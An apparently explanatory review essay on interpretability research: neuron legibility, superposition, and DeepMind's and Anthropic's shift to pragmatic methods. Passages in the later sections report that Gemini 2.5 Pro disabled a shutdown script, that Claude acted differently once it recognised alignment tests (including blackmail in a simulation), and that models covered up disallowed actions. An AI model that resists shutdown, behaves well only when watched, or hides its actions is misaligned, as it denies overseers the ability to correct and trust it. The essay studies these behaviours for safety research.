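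The cat-and-car neuron is a good test of the idea because it was the standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and the fronts of cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. If so, the neuron detects a single simple shape, and "cats and cars" was a bad description of it.

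This is plausible, but anyone who looks for something in common between two kinds of picture will probably find it. The V-shape account is more convincing if it predicts new cases. The neuron should respond to a V that isn't part of a cat or a car, and respond less to cats and cars whose V is hidden. Later layers should also use the neuron as a V detector.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah had interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stored the car signal in dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. When Cammarata re-examined the circuit, he found that no later neuron reads that combination. He describes the circuit as ordinary generalisation, and says he knows of no other published example with the right structure.

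Cammarata's retrained image models are stronger evidence, because they test a prediction. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data but added newer architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer then became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for specific kinds. If networks combined unrelated concepts in one neuron when they ran short of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the strangest mixtures.

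### What "one main job" means

Neurons in language models such as Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, can have positive or negative activations, so Cammarata treats the two signs of each neuron, its "poles", separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

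Many of the 90% also have what he calls offshoots. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" during training grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains why the meanings belong together, but someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably count two separate meanings. The estimate also depends on how many weak activations we count. A neuron for the Titanic activates strongly for the ship and weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

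Cammarata says all this himself and advises against treating the figure as precise. He included it because early readers wanted a number. It seems fair to read it as a claim that most neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, which is weaker than saying that each has a single meaning. The weaker claim would still differ greatly from the usual view, though the classification depends on human judgement about what counts as related.

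Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts's complaint was more reasonable in October, before a companion paper with measurements appeared in November.

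### How demanding are the tests?

That paper is *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This model also has a shared expert that processes every token.

At every token, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, so most of what these neurons contribute comes from their strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

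A small percentage rise in loss can be equivalent to training with much less compute. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a rise of about 0.4% corresponded to losing 18% of the training compute, and a rise of about 5% to losing 73%. The conversion will be different for a model of 35 billion parameters. Still, the weak activations probably matter more than one would think from the 2.9% rise, even if the damage to the model's abilities was modest, as Tigges and colleagues report.

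They then had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a random passage usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject and even a vague description is enough to rule it out. The mistaken coffee description from the section on single features would probably pass too.

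The figure is even less impressive when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in a thousand, and a description is right 95% of the time both for passages that activate it and for those that don't. In 100,000 passages, the description would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also flag 4,995 of the others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron. We would want to test a description's precision on near misses, such as passages on the same subject that leave the neuron inactive.

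Two further tests are more demanding. In one, a language model used a neuron's description to simulate its strong activations token by token, and the researchers put the simulated values into the network in place of the real ones. This achieved 73% of the maximum possible repair of the damage from removing the neuron. In the other, the descriptions helped a model write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised the usual examples would be unlikely to help a model write such text.

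The team grouped a neuron's activations by which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than by whether the texts look alike, and counted each distinct pattern as a mode. This is perhaps the part of the work most relevant to mechanisms. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the team acknowledges that some have several unrelated modes.

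### More neurons in larger models

The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked it on 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
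|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold. Whether this makes larger models "cleaner" depends on whether we care about how selective the neurons are, which the share measures, or about how many we would have to read to account for a prediction to this accuracy. For the largest Gemma model, we would have to read more than a quarter of a million at every token.

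The group also found that the 7.8% figure for Goodfire's model depends on leaving the shared expert untouched. When the shared expert's neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% under Goodfire's rule. It needs 12% if all the active neurons are ranked together.

Expert neurons may also look more selective than they are because the router has already sorted the tokens. If one expert receives mostly legal text, its neurons will seem to be about law even if they would also respond to other kinds of text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router. They haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where a token's identity influences the choice of expert much less. They also plan to check the 90% claim, which none of these counts test.

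A particular behaviour may need far fewer neurons than general prediction does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and uses them to trace circuits directly. If this holds widely, researchers could build attribution graphs without the errors of a replacement model, at least for the MLP layers.

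### Is there superposition in the neurons?

Neurons could be legible despite the earlier evidence for superposition if the superposition occurs elsewhere in the network. Linda Linsefors, one of the researchers behind VPD, argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) that well-trained transformers near full capacity compress features in the residual stream and not in the MLP neurons.

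The residual stream needs compression more than the MLP layers do. In the VPD model, it has 768 dimensions, while the four MLP layers have 12,288 neurons in total. Linsefors also expects that superposition throughout the network would create too much noise, because computations that share neurons interfere with one another, and that correcting the resulting errors would not be worthwhile.

Her remaining argument is that if the MLP layers ran more computations than they have neurons, VPD should have needed more pieces than neurons to capture them, but it found fewer. The whole decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, including those in attention. This is suggestive, but it relies on VPD having found nearly everything. A network reduced to its important pieces recovered only about a tenth of the training compute, and some of the missing computation might be in superposition.

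Other evidence comes from neurons' effects on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about password-cracking software and one about who wrote the Gospels. On both prompts, the neuron raises the score of "John", for the program John the Ripper in the first and the evangelist in the second. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

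So a neuron can respond to several kinds of input and still make one kind of contribution. This weakens the old argument that polysemantic neurons are evidence of superposition. So does the possibility, raised at the start, that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. Neither point affects the evidence that the residual stream is crowded.

### Would describable neurons give us the algorithm?

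The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes the old hope that if each neuron stood for a simple concept, we might be able to work out the network's algorithm by seeing which neurons feed into which. If Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has a short, accurate description, how much of that hope would be fulfilled?

The connections would still be hard to interpret, because neurons in different layers communicate through the residual stream. If the stream is in superposition, a neuron for Arabic script could connect strongly to one for French verbs, although the two are never active together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that even a perfect set of features would have this problem, and the same reasoning applies to perfect neurons.

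Neuron descriptions also leave out attention. A description of the "John" neuron doesn't explain how the model moved information from the word "Gospel" to the position where it predicts the name. VPD has an advantage here because it splits attention and MLP weights in the same way, but so far it has been applied only to a small model.

Many neurons also act together. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, though most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. We could describe each of them correctly and still not know why their sum favours the right answer over a similar wrong one. Neurons can be useful without such an explanation. Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do and help an auditor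 find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text could still fail on the unusual prompts that produce unexpected, harmful behaviour. Researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to explain and anticipate such behaviour, as *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out in a reply to the Goodfire posts. Weak activations are a particular worry because the tests mostly set them aside, and they may become important in unfamiliar situations.

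A much harder test would be to replace many neurons at once with values predicted from their descriptions, on text that wasn't used to write those descriptions, and see whether the model still works. When only one neuron is simulated, thousands of real ones still do the computation, but errors in thousands of simulated neurons could accumulate. Even passing this test might not be enough to show how the model computes. In the small network for modular addition, Nanda's team successfully replaced most of the neurons with formulas but did not explain how the neurons' outputs add up to the wave that the answer depends on, which another group worked out.

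## Is a complete account of a large model still the aim?

Much of the work on neurons and weights assumes that the eventual goal is to explain a whole model. Two of the field's best-known teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, no longer treat this as their main goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's change, Nanda describes one version of the old hope, which was to reverse-engineer a model so fully that researchers could "say for sure there's no deception there". If researchers stop aiming for a complete account, the main thing they give up is the chance to make such a claim, which is much stronger than any in the Dallas or rabbit examples.

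### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the team's new approach. Researchers first choose a goal that would make future AI safer, such as getting models to behave the same whether or not they suspect they are being tested. They then find a task on current models that measures progress towards that goal, and try the simplest methods first.

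The team thinks near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. SAEs and similar methods leave an error that shows no sign of going away, and networks often compensate for an ablation, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, so producing an answer takes far more computation than producing a single token. Networks designed to be interpretable, such as weight-sparse transformers, show no sign of becoming efficient enough for leading models.

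The team's experience with SAEs mattered too. It spent much of 2024 on them, at first mainly trying to lower the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year, because it was unclear what a lower error would let anyone do. The team learned more from tests on particular tasks. It had expected a classifier built from a few describable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. SAEs also did poorly at removing particular knowledge from a model, known as unlearning. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that SAEs also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

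SAEs were more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. For example, researchers used them to find features active on people and places the model can recall facts about. Steering with these features could make a model produce a made-up answer instead of "I don't know", or respond "I don't know" to a simple question. The team concluded that SAEs were good for discovery but didn't justify the amount of work going into them.

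One of the team's main examples of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's usual alignment tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two prompts, one about a test and one about a real user, and subtracted this direction from its activations during the tests. The rate of misbehaviour then rose to about 8%. SAE features worked no better than this one direction.

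The intervention exposed a real problem with the tests, but the 8% figure is less certain. According to Google DeepMind, several other directions also stopped Claude from mentioning that it was in a test, but didn't make it resort to blackmail in a simulated scenario. Someone who had tried only those directions might have concluded that Claude was safe. Without knowing more about the mechanism, researchers can't easily tell which directions remove the suspicion of a test and which have some other effect.

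The critical review *balancing rigor and utility* broadly agrees with the new approach but points out that it gives researchers no way to notice when a task has stopped tracking the real goal. For instance, a lie detector that only recognised explicit admissions could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception. The DeepMind team acknowledges this danger.

A commenter on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* objects that nobody can plan the most important discoveries around their uses. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both could be right, since a field can support both kinds of research. The DeepMind team calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't ask everyone to stop.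 Nanda himself sounds more pessimistic. The introduction to his interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, reports that he thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead.

### Anthropic's reasons for looking inside

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing how models think at different levels of abstraction.

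One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, so someone has to investigate why.

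These reasons count against some of the simple methods that the DeepMind team recommends. In one of the team's studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read Gemini's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The team relied on the written reasoning to reveal the confusion and didn't need to look inside the model. If the written reasoning of future models reveals less, researchers will have to study activations more closely, even if they no longer hope to explain all of them.

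One of Anthropic's newer methods describes activations in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to turn an activation into a short text and another to turn the text back into an activation. They score the pair by how close the result is to the original. The team used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6. As Šekrst and Geld recount, early versions of the model seemed to treat an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. The descriptions of the model's state were rough, but they were enough to lead the team to the cause, which was faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

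### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal in *an ambitious vision for interpretability* (December 2025). He compares the practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be confusing or wrong. A debugger shows directly what the program is doing, which often exposes several false assumptions at once. A similarly direct view of a model would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that the model shares its developers' goals or that it is only pretending to.

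Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply to future models. If researchers don't know why a safety method works, they won't know when it will stop working. He compares relying on such a method to fixing software by changing vaguely relevant settings until the problem goes away.

He thinks the field has made measurable progress. The attention heads in GPT-2's circuit for names have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. In weight-sparse models, his team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI trained the sparse models to be simple and GPT-2 is an ordinary model. Parts chosen at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than the parts in the published circuits.

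Gao and the DeepMind team disagree about how to measure progress. Gao wants stricter tests of whether an explanation is right. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so researchers have to start with weaker ones and gradually make them harder. The DeepMind team would judge reverse-engineering by what it lets people do. That approach keeps researchers from spending years improving a score that may not matter, but it could also undervalue an explanation that has no immediate use. Gao's modest next goal is a fully interpretable counterpart of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. He expects that studying it would make the next model easier to explain, though he admits that a full understanding of neural networks may be impossible.

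Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* is more confident. The company wants to build leading AI systems that people can understand and design intentionally, and it mainly doubts whether this will happen before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. Cammarata, whose neuron essay is part of this programme, wants AI agents to run huge numbers of experiments on a network's neurons and circuits. That would address one practical objection to complete accounts, that they need so much human work. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, DeepMind researchers spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the parts they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Agents could do such work much faster, but somebody would still have to check that their explanations hold in other formats.

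### How much of a model do researchers understand?

Cammarata writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Jacob Hilton of ARC, the nonprofit behind AlgZoo, replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, according to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. He thought Cammarata's essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

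The summary doesn't define Hilton's percentage, and the figure depends heavily on what is counted. Cammarata's count of neurons with one main job gives about 90%. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they traced. If we count parameters, 0.01% of a trillion-parameter model is 100 million, but the largest network ARC considers more or less fully understood has 32. By that standard, even 0.01% would be too high.

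Cammarata and Hilton could therefore both be right, since a description of every neuron would still not describe the model's algorithm. There is no agreed way to measure how much of a model is unexplained, so it seems best to read Hilton's number as a rough statement that the unexplained part is overwhelmingly large.

### Can a complex system have a short explanation?

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that more time will produce a complete account. They argue that large AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak connections produce patterns that the individual parts don't have. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less.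 If such a short explanation were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a much simpler model instead.

AI Frontiers also quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton on a network that recognises pedestrians. If simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, he said, people would have solved the problem long ago. A short explanation leaves out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones.

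The argument is strong against the hope of explaining everything in one paragraph, but an explanation can be longer than that. The instructions for looking up a word in a dictionary take a few lines, even though the dictionary has thousands of pages. Similarly, researchers might find a short account of how a model retrieves a fact and leave the facts in a long list. They could also consult a long explanation one part at a time, as programmers do with software that nobody knows in full.

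A commenter on *an ambitious vision for interpretability* objects to this reply because answering one question about a model with certainty also requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere makes the answer wrong. The relevant part of the model might be small, but showing that nothing else is relevant could require a complete explanation of the model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons. In this approach, called representation engineering, researchers find a pattern that corresponds to honesty, for example, and strengthen or weaken it. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, so studying individual parts may reveal less than studying how they are organised.

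### Why it is harder to show that something is absent

Suppose a gas tank has a pressure gauge. If the pressure rises because the tank got warmer, we can explain the rise correctly without describing any particular molecule. We can also use that explanation to lower the pressure by cooling the tank. But we can't use the gauge to find out whether the tank contains a trace of poison, because the poison would hardly change the pressure. This doesn't make the explanation wrong or unfinished, since it supports claims about pressure and not about every substance in the tank.

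The Gemini explanation has the same limit. Changing the prompt showed that conflicting instructions caused the behaviour in that setting, but it didn't rule out that Gemini would resist a shutdown for another reason.

Higher-level explanations can also be wrong at their own level. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether Claude secretly recognised tests, and both steering the model and editing the prompts had the effects they expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but point out that a state that tracks only how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way. The evidence therefore doesn't yet show that Claude believes it is being tested.

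One well-tested example can be enough, though, to show that a model represents something. The swap of Texas for California is good evidence that Claude represents the state, even if we know little about the rest of the network. But to show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, researchers would have to consider every place where one could be and every kind of input that could activate it.

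A simple calculation shows how much coverage matters. Let p be the chance, before any search, that a model contains a certain harmful mechanism. Researchers search a share c of the model, and if the mechanism is there, they recognise it with probability d. If they find nothing, the chance that it exists is

p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd)

This assumes that the mechanism is in one place and is equally likely to be anywhere. With an invented starting chance of 10%, the results are:

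| Share searched | Chance of recognising it | Chance that it exists anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100% | 9.999% |
| 90% | 50% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 100% | 1.1% |
| 99.9% | 100% | 0.01% |

Researchers would learn almost nothing about whether a model contains a harmful mechanism from a perfect search of 0.01% of it. A search of 90% is much less informative if they might see the mechanism and not recognise it, which could easily happen if it is spread over many harmless-looking parts. Assuming that the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the model is probably too favourable for real models, because unusual inputs can produce mostly error nodes, and the mechanism might matter only on such inputs.

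The English descriptions of activations have gaps of this kind. Šekrst and Geld report that the rebuilt activations capture about 60–80% of the variance, and that each autoencoder examines a single layer. They worry that a regulator could treat the lack of an alarming description as proof that nothing is wrong. A description of a hidden plan would be a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one would be weak evidence about the other layers or the missing 20–40% of the variance.

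Researchers can sometimes show that a model doesn't do something without a complete account of how it works. If a model can process only 4,000 tokens at a time and has no other memory, it can't respond to a word that appeared 5,000 tokens ago, whatever its weights are. Researchers can also test whether an applicant's name affected one decision by changing the name and running the model again. Deception is harder to rule out because no known limit of the architecture prevents it and no single change to a prompt tests for every form of it.

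The DeepMind team's new goals mostly avoid claims of this kind. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. Researchers would have to find out whether the model did so deliberately or out of confusion, and convince the people who must decide what to do. They could do this by explaining that one event well, even if most of the model remained unexplained.

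A mathematician commenting on Gao's post asks whether researchers might instead explain each region of possible inputs separately, and cover all the relevant regions, without ever finding one explanation for the whole model. Together, these explanations could still rule out a harmful mechanism if they left no gaps. But it would be hard to know that they left none, since the input that triggers the mechanism may be one that nobody thought to include.
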